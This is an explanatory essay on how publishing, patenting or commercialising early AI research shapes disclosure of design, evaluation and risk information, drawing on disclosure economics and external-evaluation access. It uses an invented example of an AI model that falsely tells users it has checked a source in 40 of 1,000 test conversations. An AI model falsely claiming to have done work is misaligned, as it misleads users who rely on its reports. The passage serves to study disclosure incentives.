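# Publishing or commercialising early-stage AI research, and what it does to the disclosure of safety-relevant work

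## The choice facing an early-stage team, and what each route reveals

Early-stage AI research is work on a method or system before a product is on sale. It takes place in universities, start-ups and the laboratories of large companies. A team with a new result can publish it, build a business on it, or try to do both. The choice determines much of what outsiders will learn about how the system works, how it behaved in tests and what harm it might do.

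Publishing and selling can be compatible. A researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, whose first spin-off company Amazon bought, argues in an essay that today's laboratory AI technology is likely to be out of date in 6 to 12 months. The researcher concludes that a start-up has to do its own research and let its scientists publish, or the best of them will go elsewhere. The essay's slogan is "Build it, publish it, ship it", but a firm that follows this advice still chooses what to include in its papers.

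### Three kinds of information, and who receives them

Design information covers a system's architecture, training data, training method and computing power. Evaluation information covers the tests a developer ran and their results, including failures. Risk information covers what the developer knows or suspects about harm the system could cause, including past incidents. Any of this counts as safety-relevant work if outsiders need it to judge or reduce harm.

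Discussions of "openness" in AI tend to focus on design. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the Model Openness Framework of White and colleagues, which divides a model into 17 components that a developer can release or withhold. Most are design information, such as the architecture, the training code and the weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work). The list also includes evaluation results and the model card, a developer's short report on its model. It has no separate component for incidents or untested suspicions, so a developer could release every component without disclosing a harm it had begun to worry about.

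Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide a release decision into content, timing and distribution. Distribution is the easiest for newcomers to overlook. The general public is only one audience. Investors may hear about the design in confidence. Customers receive instructions for use and whatever else their contract promises. Regulators get what the law requires and what companies volunteer, which has not been much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks.

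Different recipients also need different information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers models that a company uses only internally. Benchmark scores would let outsiders follow jumps in ability, and details of how independently a model works and who oversees it would indicate how bad an accident could be.

A firm can give vetted outside researchers more access to a model than it gives the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies what these evaluators receive by access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them and permits further training. Time before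 release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The norm of open communication

Scientists inherit a strong presumption in favour of publishing. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) gives the classic statement of this norm, holding that findings belong to the scientific community, that the discoverer's only property right is recognition, and that recognition depends on publication. Merton calls secrecy the antithesis of the norm. He cites Henry Cavendish, a physicist who kept important discoveries to himself. Colleagues esteemed his talent, but the institution of science still condemned the suppression.

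Scientists have never followed the norm of openness completely. Sociologists also describe a counter-norm of secrecy, which Mallick summarises in *Counter Norms*: scientists guard their newest findings to secure priority, patents or applications. In AI, Whittlestone and Ovadya report strong norms of openness and a backlash against a closed-access journal, but they add that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, or enough data and code for an easy replication. The reasons are often practical or commercial and unrelated to safety.

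### What each route normally reveals

A peer-reviewed paper usually gives the fullest public account of a method. At NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, reviewers judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, they consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. The guidelines describe a model paper as one from which an expert could reproduce the results.

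Peer review tests whether the claims in a manuscript hold up, but it offers weak protection against an unwelcome result that the authors left out. NeurIPS reviewers work mainly from nine pages of text. They may leave the supplementary material unread, and the conference encourages but does not require authors to submit code. Authors fill in a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of its questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Under the conference's code of ethics, authors should communicate known or anticipated harms, including deceptive interactions. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it, although the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

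Such a result is also hard to publish on its own. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, a negative result that is a paper's main contribution must contradict a popular belief and matter to the field. A troubling test result is therefore more likely to be published as part of a paper about a successful method.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online without waiting for review, so it reveals the same things as the paper, but sooner. Company blog posts and technical reports also have no outside referee, and the company chooses the tests, the level of detail and the date. This group includes system cards, in which developers report on a released model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some are very long, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring.

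A patent gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from using an invention, in return for a description from which a skilled person could carry it out. A patent can therefore contain a good deal of design information, but it does not have to report failed tests or suspected harms. A trade secret is valuable knowledge that the law protects only while its owner keeps it confidential, so it reveals nothing to the public during that time. The next section discusses what secrecy is worth to a firm.

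Released weights let anyone run, probe and alter a model, but not rebuild it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) distinguishes "open weights" models, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from fully open ones such as OLMo, whose developer Ai2 also releases the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that many releases called "open" leave out the data and code, and that licence terms against misuse are often hard to enforce. Weights also don't show what the developer found in its own tests.

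Paid access through an interface reveals the least about a system's design, because customers see only its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more, because some unusual failures are hard to find by querying. It says auditors also need "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data and the findings of internal evaluations. The two positions are compatible, since querying can show that a fault exists but is much worse at showing where it came from or whether the developer already knew about it.

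Teams can combine these routes, as DeepSeek did with R1. It released a preprint and the model's weights in January 2025, then published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the supplementary material disclosed the cost of training R1 for the first time, the equivalent of $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. It also reported that the team clarified the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety in response to referees. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) highlighted the finding that open-source systems are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, a risk that applies to DeepSeek's own product.

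The training data stayed private. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* summarises a later commentary that objected to this and to the limited safety evaluation. The fuller account of safety came about eight months after the model became available for anyone to download.

### Why the order of steps matters for patents

A team that wants a patent in Europe generally has to file before it discloses its invention. The European Patent Office (1999) explains that European law makes novelty an absolute condition and has no general grace period. An invention is new only if nobody, including the inventor, has made it available to the public before the filing date, whether in writing, in speech, by use or in any other way. The European Patent Office's *C. Novelty*, part of its collection of case law, adds that the place, manner and language of the disclosure generally make no difference.

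A preprint posted on Monday can defeat a European application filed on Tuesday. *Patents for academics* (2024), a guide from the patent attorney firm AJ Park, warns that even a conversation with one member of the public may also be enough, and that the "future work" paragraph of an article can make a later invention obvious. The European exceptions last only six months and cover only disclosures made without the inventor's consent or at certain specified events.

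American law is more lenient. Under the U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; novelty* (2017), an inventor's own disclosure does not count against a patent application filed within one year. Putting the invention on sale also starts the one-year period, so a start-up that files too late can lose its patent rights even if it has published nothing.

The usual approach is to file a patent application first and publish afterwards. Before filing, the team talks to investors only under a non-disclosure agreement. After filing, it can publish whatever the application covers, though AJ Park advises against revealing improvements that the team still hopes to add. For a well-organised team, this approach may delay publication only briefly.

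### One team, three routes

Suppose four university researchers find a training method that cuts the computing power needed to train an AI assistant by a third. In a test of 1,000 conversations, an assistant trained this way falsely tells the user 40 times that it has checked a source. An assistant they trained in the ordinary way does this 5 times in 1,000. This example is invented, but the team's choice between publishing and commercialising is a common one.

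If the team only writes a paper, other laboratories can read the method and try it. If the paper includes the test, they can also repeat it, and anyone who copies the method gets the warning too. The team has a scholarly reason to include the test and no product to protect, but if it leaves the test out, reviewers won't know to ask about the 40 conversations.

If the team founds a start-up without publishing, the method becomes a trade secret and customers buy access to the assistant. Some of them will run into the fault. If the assistant makes a false claim in 4 of every 100 similar conversations, a customer who has 50 of them has an 87% chance of encountering at least one. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 5%. Customers can recognise a false claim only if they can find out whether the assistant checked the source, and even then they cannot tell that the training method caused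 it. The company may well repair the fault, which would help its users even if nothing is published. But another laboratory that later discovers the same method will have no warning of the fault.

Disclosure can vary most when a team both publishes and commercialises its work. The team files for a patent, posts a paper and then sells the assistant. The paper may include the method and the deception test, or only the method and its savings, particularly if managers have to clear it first.

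| What outsiders learn | Paper only | Start-up only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training method (design) | A description that experts can try | Nothing, while the secret holds | A description in the patent application and the paper, perhaps without some practical details |
| Data and weights (design) | Only what the team chooses to release | Normally nothing | Often nothing; customers get the interface |
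| The deception test (evaluation) | The test and its result, if the authors include them | Whatever customers discover for themselves | The test and its result, if the company leaves them in |
| Suspected harm and incidents (risk) | The authors' concerns at the time of writing | Public complaints, and anything the law compels | Concerns in the paper; later incidents only if the company reports them |
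| Timing | Soon after the result | At launch, later or never | After the patent filing |

Rivals would pay for the method because it would make their own training cheaper. The test result is of little use to a firm that wants to copy the product, but very useful to people who rely on the assistant and to laboratories doing similar work. A firm can therefore share the test result and hide the method, or share the method and hide the test result, so the number of papers it publishes is a poor measure of how much it discloses about safety.

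The separation is not perfect. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with grey-box access can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that details of safeguards could help attackers. They think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and limits on who sees which document can contain most of this danger, and that outside testing earns a company trust. A finding without its method is also harder to interpret, since readers cannot tell whether it results from the method or from something peculiar to the team's data. And a company may want to hide a bad result for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as its effect on sales.

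The hypothetical start-up could publish the test questions, the 40 failures in 1,000 and the comparison with ordinary training, but keep its training method secret. Other laboratories could then run the same test on their own models without learning the cheaper way to train them.

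## Economic theory: why methods are published, patented or kept secret

The four researchers with the cheaper training method could also try to sell the idea itself to a larger laboratory. Suppose the laboratory spends $30 million on computing for each new model, so the method would save it about $10 million of that. Its managers will want to know how the method works before they pay. If the researchers explain it, the laboratory can use the method without paying, but if they refuse, the managers have to guess what they are buying.

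*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes the problem that economists call Arrow's disclosure paradox. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. An enforceable property right would solve this, because the seller could reveal the idea and still charge for its use. Without one, Arrow thought, a buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past. If one method in ten is worth $10 million and the rest are worthless, such a buyer will offer about $1 million, even for the valuable one.

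The researchers can narrow the gap by showing the finished assistant and the computing bill but not the method, or by explaining the method under a non-disclosure agreement. The laboratory still has to trust that the method will work on larger models, and it may not want to sign an agreement if its own staff are pursuing a similar idea. A team that cannot get a fair price for its idea has a reason to use the idea rather than sell it, which often means founding a company and disclosing little about how it works.

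Arrow thought that no owner could control information completely. Using it reveals part of it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to define in law where one idea ends and the next begins. He imagines an inventor who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. A second inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using the first one's discovery, but patent law would need impossibly fine distinctions to make him pay for it.

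Society also loses when the owner succeeds, because passing on information costs almost nothing and the most efficient arrangement would be to give it to everyone free. But then nobody could earn a living from research. Firms profit from a discovery by restricting its use, and Arrow expected that even then they would do too little research.

### The reward for being first

University science avoids the paradox because scientists do not sell their findings. Dasgupta and David (1985) extended Arrow's analysis to university science in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*. They distinguished science from technology by its goals rather than by the usual criteria, such as how abstract or practical the research is. Scientists aim to add to public knowledge, whereas technologists pursue the income that a discovery can bring its owner. By this standard, a training method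 counts as science if a university develops it and as technology if a start-up does.

Dasgupta and David (1994) returned to science's reputation-based rewards in *Toward a new economics of science*. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) draw on their work and describe the rule of priority as an incentive scheme for disclosure. The rule gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, which a scientist can prove only by publishing. That credit builds the reputation that leads to jobs, grants and promotions. Scientists are therefore rewarded for an idea only once it is public, even though disclosure would ruin its price if they wanted to sell it.

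The same race for priority also leads scientists to keep secrets, against the norm of disclosure. A scientist who has revealed enough to establish one claim may withhold whatever would help to win the next. Because the finding is free to all, someone other than its users has to pay for the work, and Dasgupta and David conclude that science has a lasting need for public subsidy.

### Why early stages suit universities

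Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, base their case for academic research on a trade-off between creative control and focus. Scientists in a university choose their own questions and accept lower pay for that freedom. A firm can direct its scientists to the most profitable work, but has to pay them more to give up control. This argument does not depend on ideas leaking, because, as Urenio Watch's *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (2005) points out, the model assumes full protection of intellectual property at every stage.

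Suppose, using invented figures, that one stage of a project succeeds half the time if a scientist works on it. A firm pays the scientist 3 and makes sure that the work gets done. A university pays 1, but its scientist chooses this project only half the time. At the last stage, success is worth 100. On average, the firm would gain 47 (half of 100, less 3) and the university 24 (a quarter of 100, less 1), so the project is worth more at the firm. At the first stage, many uncertain steps remain, and success may be worth only 5. The firm would then lose 0.5 on average, while the university would gain 0.25.

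A firm could promise its scientists the same freedom, but it would be tempted to break the promise as soon as one line of work looked profitable. Scientists who expect this will want the higher salary from the start. A university is valuable in the model because it commits in advance to preserving their freedom.

Academics who are free to choose their problems may still choose useful ones. A faculty member interviewed by Chattopadhyay, Honore and Won for *Academic Entrepreneurs and Market Opportunities in Artificial Intelligence* said that researchers gain reputation in a university by doing foundational work that others can build on. In their sample of 1,023 AI start-ups, those with an academic founder pursued 13% more market opportunities than the others.

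Aghion and colleagues' model concerns who controls a project, and a university could still keep its results secret. But universities reward researchers for being first to publish a result, so a field that does its early work in universities will tend to publish its early methods. The argument is weaker for AI research that needs very large computing budgets, because a university's advantage in the model is that it saves on salaries, and this saving matters little when most of the costs are for computing.

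### Bargaining over the right to publish

Firms also hire scientists who want recognition. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, model how a scientist and a firm bargain before a project starts over the wage, whether to patent and how much to publish. The last two choices produce four possible outcomes.

| | No publication | Publication |
|---|---|---|
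| **No patent** | Secrecy: the method stays inside the firm | Open science: anyone can read the method and use it |
| **Patent** | Commercial science: the patent is the only public description | Patent-paper pair: anyone can read the method, but users may need a licence |

The formula for Coca-Cola is a well-known trade secret. Companies also often patent and publish the same research, which creates a patent-paper pair. Researchers at Cetus Corporation did this with their technique for copying DNA, which led to a Nobel Prize. Gans and colleagues cite a study of journal articles by industry authors in which 54% of the biotechnology articles and 30% of the nanotechnology articles belonged to such a pair.

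In the model the scientist cares about pay and recognition, and the firm cares only about profit. Publishing more brings the scientist more recognition but makes it likelier that a rival will learn enough to compete. Because the wage can compensate either side, the two settle on the outcome with the largest combined gain. Leaving patents aside, they publish a little more as long as

b > Δ × f

where b is the value of the extra recognition, Δ is the profit the firm loses if a rival competes effectively, and f is the increase in the probability that this happens. Suppose an extra page of detail is worth 2 to the scientist and raises the chance of competition by five percentage points. If competition would cost the firm 30, the expected loss is 1.5 and the page goes in. If it would cost 60, the expected loss is 3 and the page stays out.

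The scientist pays for part of this privilege through a lower wage. With equal bargaining power, and for a given level of disclosure, each additional unit of recognition lowers the wage by half a unit. According to Gans and colleagues, Scott Stern's 2004 wage study found that scientists accept lower salaries in return for being able to publish. Stern compared different job offers to the same scientists. Comparing different people could hide the trade-off, because the ablest scientists may command both a high salary and the freedom to publish. His study predates the current market for AI researchers, who may value publication quite differently.

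A patent can reduce what a firm loses by publishing. If the patent blocks imitators, the firm has less to fear from their reading its paper. And if the patent already describes the discovery, the paper may tell rivals nothing new. Gans and colleagues give the example of BLNK, a gene whose discoverers disclosed no more in their journal article than in their patent. But a patent can also increase the loss from publishing, because a firm that hopes to license it to later researchers will get a smaller fee if they can learn what they need from the paper and find a way around the patent.

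It is unclear which of these effects is stronger. Gans and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper (October 2013) that stronger patents were likely to make firms more open. In their September 2014 revision, they limited this prediction to cases where licence income matters little or where patents reliably stop later researchers from working around them.

The evidence they cite is suggestive at best. Open science is most common in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals. Between 1985 and 1997, scientists at the drug company Merck published over 10,000 papers, while those at the chip maker Intel published 665. This fits the idea that patents make publishing safer. At IBM, by contrast, inventors published less in the 1990s, when the company was encouraging patenting, a policy it began in 1989, and coming to rely more on licence fees. This fits the argument about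 licence income, although the researchers who documented the decline in publishing do not claim that the patent policy caused it.

In 2000, a joint announcement by Bill Clinton and Tony Blair raised doubts about the strength of gene patents, and in 2001 the requirements for obtaining them became stricter. Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company, published 52 research articles in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004. Gans and colleagues think it published less because its patents offered less protection. But its patent filings rose over the same period, from 77 in 1999 to more than 100 a year, and a change in its business could equally explain the drop in publication.

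In the model, whether scientists publish can also depend on whether they expect others to. Part of a scientist's recognition comes from later citations, which arrive only if the next group of researchers also publishes. A field may therefore settle into either general publication or general secrecy under the same economic conditions. If a few leading AI laboratories stop publishing, the reward for publishing falls for everyone who works on the same problems.

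A firm may also allow publication to get results sooner. It cannot easily specify a scientist's mental effort in a contract, but a scientist who is allowed to publish has a reason to work faster. When two firms are racing for the same patent, delay is more damaging, so firms in the model allow publication in a wider range of cases.

The model treats disclosure as a single quantity, so it cannot distinguish a recipe from a warning, such as the hypothetical team's deception test. The next section covers a firm's reasons for withholding a warning, which differ from its reasons for withholding a recipe.

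### Secrecy in a growing market

Suppose a method is worth 10 to a firm that keeps it secret. If the firm publishes, it loses 4 to imitators but gains 5, because scientists will accept lower pay and investors and customers will find the firm more credible. Publishing is therefore worth 11, so the firm publishes. Now suppose the market grows tenfold and the loss to imitators grows with it, while the gains from publishing stay at 5. Secrecy is then worth 100 and publishing 65, so the firm keeps the method secret.

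| | Original market | Market ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Value if kept secret | 10 | 100 |
| Loss to imitators if published | 4 | 40 |
| Gain in hiring and credibility | 5 | 5 |
| Value if published | 11 | 65 |

The firm now keeps its method secret, although its scientists want to publish as much as ever. It would do so after any market growth of more than a quarter, not only a tenfold rise, because the loss to imitators then exceeds 5 and secrecy is more profitable.

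The result depends heavily on assuming that the gains stay fixed. If the firm hired ten times as many scientists and each accepted the same pay cut, the gains could rise to 50, and publishing would again be the better choice, by 110 to 100. The assumption fits a company whose sales grow much faster than its research staff.

The example also assumes that the secret never gets out. In practice, staff who leave take the knowledge with them, as Arrow noted, and other laboratories may make the same discovery independently. Suppose that either event would cost the firm 40 in the larger market, the same as publishing. Secrecy is still the better choice unless the chance of losing the secret is above 87.5%. Even a certain leak does less damage if it comes a year later. But independent rediscovery does further harm, because the rival that publishes first gets the credit, and the firm will struggle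 to persuade recruits that it had the idea earlier.

A firm can also publish late. If AI techniques go out of date in 6 to 12 months, as the Max Planck researcher's essay suggests, a paper held back for a year is of little use to competitors. The firm's scientists still get a publication from their work, unless someone else has published it first.

### Why patents protect AI methods poorly

A good patent would let a firm publish without losing much to imitators. Drug companies often have this protection, because if a rival sells a patented molecule, the owner can buy the pill and analyse it. A training method leaves no such evidence. A competitor can read the patent and use the method in its own data centre, and customers see only the finished model, so the patent's owner may never learn that anyone copied it.

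Arrow's problem of defining an idea is also acute in AI. A competitor can change a method slightly, keep most of the benefit and argue that it is a different method. European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such, so applicants have to claim a technical use, which may leave other uses unprotected. A patent can also take years to obtain, and the method may be obsolete by then.

In Gans and colleagues' model, a patent that describes a method but does little to block imitators makes competition more likely, so the firm is better off without one. It will keep the method secret if recognition is worth little compared with the profit at stake, and publish without a patent if recognition is worth a lot. Weak patents therefore tend to rule out the compromise of both patenting and publishing the method (a patent-paper pair).

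Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told *Science* that AI companies have learned they often gain little from disclosing technical advances, whereas drug companies can protect published discoveries with patents. In the same news story, Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, gives as a classic cautionary example Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Google patented aspects of the technology, but "I don't think anybody's paying Google for that," he says (Celina Zhao, *Science*, reprinted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*).

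Publishing the transformer may have been the right decision for Google even without licence fees. Google also uses transformers, and it can benefit from improvements that other laboratories publish. Nobody knows how long it could have kept the architecture secret, or whether another group would soon have found something similar. But a manager who sees competitors build large businesses on a published method without paying for it may well decide not to publish the next one.

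### Why some firms publish anyway

Recruitment is the most direct reason to publish, and Stern's results suggest that publishing can save a firm money. A young company may need the credibility even more than the savings. It has no long record of successful products, but a paper that experts can check will help convince investors and future staff of its ability. Publishing is also a partial answer to Arrow's paradox. The firm gives away one idea to show that it can produce others, so buyers can better judge the ideas they cannot see.

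A firm may also want its technology to become a standard. If outside developers build tools around its model, the model becomes more useful at no cost to the firm, and the developers will be reluctant to switch. Released weights serve this purpose better than a paper because developers can use them immediately. Weights alone do not let anyone rebuild a model, so a firm can release the weights of its current model and keep secret the techniques it will use for the next one.

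Releasing model weights for free can also weaken a market leader, because customers who can run a good model themselves will pay less for access to a slightly better one. The releasing company loses some sales too, so this makes most sense when those sales are small or when it earns its money elsewhere, for example from computing services.

The *Science* story describes a divide of roughly this kind. Leading American laboratories have increasingly kept the details of their most capable models secret, while leading Chinese companies have favoured open models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3, which the story calls one of the strongest open models to date. Competition probably doesn't fully explain the divide, since national policy and access to chips may also play a part. But if a company releases its weights mainly because it is behind, it will have less reason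 to do so once it takes the lead.

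## Economic theory: why developers report or withhold what they know about risks

A firm keeps its training method secret from rivals, but it hides a bad test result mainly from customers, who would pay less if they knew. Two economists showed in 1981 that under certain conditions hiding the result gains the firm nothing, because customers infer from its silence that the result is bad.

Suppose three developers sell AI systems for the same task. One system fails in 1% of cases, one in 5% and one in 20%. Each developer has tested its own system, but buyers know only that these three failure rates exist. A system that never failed would be worth 100 to a buyer, and a failure costs the buyer 200. Informed buyers would therefore pay 98, 90 and 60 for the three systems. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

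Three developers sell systems with failure rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, which buyers would value at 98, 90 and 60 if they knew the rates. If nobody publishes a failure rate, buyers cannot tell the systems apart and pay the average, which is about 83. The 1% developer can do better by publishing its rate and charging 98. Buyers then know that a silent developer has either the 5% or the 20% system, so they pay the average of 90 and 60, which is 75. The 5% developer now has a reason to publish too, because it can then charge 90. That leaves only the 20% developer, which gets 60 whether it publishes or not.

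Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". The argument works even for a monopolist who will never see the same customer again. If it held in every market, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

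*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but may not misreport them. He discloses everything if communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, but both conditions often fail.

### When publishing has a cost

Disclosure can inform competitors as well as customers, and economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost. Lecture slides by Zhu set out the best-known model, which Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. In that model, disclosing reduces the value of the firm by a fixed amount, so the manager discloses only news above a certain threshold. In the example, a developer publishes if

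v − c > s

where v is the price it gets after publishing, c is the proprietary cost and s is the price buyers pay a silent developer.

| | 1% developer | 5% developer | 20% developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after publishing | 98 | 90 | 60 |
| Left after a cost of 10 | 88 | 80 | 50 |
| Left after a cost of 40 | 58 | 50 | 20 |

If publishing costs 10, the 1% developer still publishes, because it keeps 88, more than the 83 it would get if everyone stayed silent. Buyers then pay a silent developer only 75, so the 5% developer also publishes and keeps 80. If publishing costs 40, nobody publishes. The 1% developer would keep only 58, less than the 60 that buyers would pay a silent developer even if they assumed the worst about it.

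At intermediate publishing costs, the outcome depends on what buyers expect. If publishing costs 20, the 1% developer has 78 left after publishing. If buyers pay 83 for a silent developer's system, it stays silent, and so do the others. But if buyers treat silence as a sign of the 20% system and pay 60, the 1% and 5% developers publish. The same firms can therefore disclose more when buyers are sceptical of silence.

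The proprietary cost of disclosing a bare failure rate is probably small, but it grows if the developer has to explain its safeguards for the result to make sense, or if a competitor's sales staff can quote the figure. When the cost is high, developers with good results also withhold them, so outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence about how dangerous its systems are.

### Doubt about whether anyone tested

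Managers also withhold information that would not help a competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why. One depends on investors being unsure whether the manager has any information to disclose.

Suppose there are now six developers, two with each kind of system. One of each pair has tested its system and the other has not, and publishing is free again. The tested 1% and 5% developers publish. The tested 20% developer hides its result and the three untested developers have none to publish, so four developers stay silent. Their systems are worth 60, 98, 90 and 60, an average of 77.

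The tested 20% developer stays silent because it gets 77 that way and would get 60 by publishing. Buyers know that some silent developers are hiding something, but not which ones, so they overpay the developer with the bad result by 17 and underpay the untested developers, whose systems are worth about 83 on average.

Hiding becomes less profitable as testing becomes more common. If only one developer in ten had not tested, the price a silent developer could charge would fall to about 66. Claiming "we have not studied this" therefore helps a firm most when many of its competitors could honestly say the same.

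### A duty to disclose and a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that requiring firms to disclose what they know about their products' risks can lead them to learn less about those risks.

Suppose testing costs 5 for half of the developers and 20 for the other half, and none of them knows its failure rate in advance. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests gets 98, 90, or 77 if it hides a bad result, which is about 88 on average. A developer that doesn't test gets 77. Testing therefore brings in about 11, which covers the cost of the cheaper tests but not the more expensive ones.

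Under a duty to disclose, a developer with a bad result gets 60 instead of 77, so the average return to a developer that tests falls to 83. A silent developer also gets 83, because buyers now believe that it has nothing to report. Testing no longer raises a developer's return, so no developer tests, even at a cost of only 5. The 20% systems sell for 83, and no one, including their developers, knows what is wrong with them.

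In the full model, a firm that learns its product's risk can adjust its price, so a test still has some value to the firm even if it has to publish the result. But that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure. If demand is linear, the test's value to the firm is exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so firms will skip some tests that are worth doing.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either a duty to disclose test results or freedom to withhold them can be the better rule. A duty to disclose protects buyers from hidden bad results and stops them from undervaluing untested products. Freedom to withhold results leads more firms to test, so more good results reach buyers. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

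Shavell (1994) had taken a firmer view in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finding that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In the example of the six developers, buyers take every system whatever the tests show, so the tests only change who gets which price, and the 5 spent on each one is wasted. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal if sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. This is more likely in AI, where developers watch a system throughout its training and may suspect a fault long before they run a formal test.

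These models leave out repairs, which are a major reason for testing software. Suppose a developer that discovers the 20% failure rate can spend 6 to bring it down to 5%. It then sells the system for 90 and keeps 84. Under a duty to disclose, testing now brings in 8 on average, so developers with cheap tests go ahead. The duty is therefore most likely to discourage testing for faults that nobody knows how to fix at a reasonable price, which in AI may include some of the most serious ones.

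If developers have a duty to test for risks, they can't plead ignorance. Buyers who know that every developer has tested can infer that a silent one is hiding a bad result, which pushes developers to disclose (the "unravelling" result). Unravelling would still fail if disclosure gave competitors too much useful information, so a government might want to require both testing and disclosure.

| Rule in the example (no repairs, no proprietary cost) | Who tests | What buyers learn | Price of a silent developer's system |
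|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | The half with cheap tests | The good results only | 77 |
| Duty to disclose | Nobody | Nothing | 83 |
| Duty to test | Everyone | All the failure rates, through unravelling | 60 |
| Both duties | Everyone | All the failure rates, by law | No developer may stay silent |

But a duty to test makes half of the developers spend 20 on a test that may not be worth the cost, and the regulator has to decide which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples of how narrow such rules can be. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. A general-purpose AI system has far more uses than a bicycle, and a list of required tests could be out of date within a year.

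Disclosure can also be hard to enforce. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out what a firm knows because it can demand documents and sworn testimony, whereas a private auditor could not reliably certify that a firm knows nothing. Heavier penalties may not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller discloses less often when the damages for withholding rise or when buyers are more likely to detect the withholding. This is plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product. A seller with mildly bad news can then stay silent, get the higher price and owe little in damages.

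### Liability and the written record

Liability for harm can make disclosure to buyers unnecessary. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers in the example would then pay 100 for any of the systems, because they would receive 200 in compensation for each failure. The developers would expect to pay out 2, 10 or 40 per system, leaving them with 98, 90 or 60 whatever they publish. They would therefore gain nothing by hiding a bad result, but could earn more by fixing the fault.

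A firm may even want to publish bad news if customers can use it to avoid harm. Polinsky and Shavell mention drugs that are safer when taken with meals. If the firm is strictly liable for harm but careless customers lose their claim, it benefits when customers take the right precautions. Similarly, an AI company that was liable when its assistant falsely claimed to have checked sources would want users to check the sources themselves.

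Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in the model take exactly the required care and so pay nothing, which leaves them as much reason to hide bad results as they had without liability. (A later section covers the law that currently applies to AI companies.)

In practice, courts also look at what a firm knew. Polinsky and Shavell cite disputes over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which the makers' knowledge of a hazard was at issue. In one, documents showed that the device maker Guidant had considered warning doctors, and this evidence would not have existed if nobody at the company had written about the hazard.

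Suppose that a developer that hides a 20% failure rate from buyers expects to pay 30 more in damages if an internal report records it. Hiding the result would leave the developer with at most 53 (83 less 30), so it would publish and take 60 instead. But a developer that foresees this before testing is in the same position as one with a duty to disclose. The test would bring in no extra money, so the developer saves money by not running it.

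The developer might also run the test but record little, which harms safety inside the company too, because engineers can't act on unrecorded results. Courts can counter this by treating the failure to test as negligence in itself. Liability then works like a duty to test, except that developers learn which tests were necessary only after someone has been harmed.

### How well the theory fits AI

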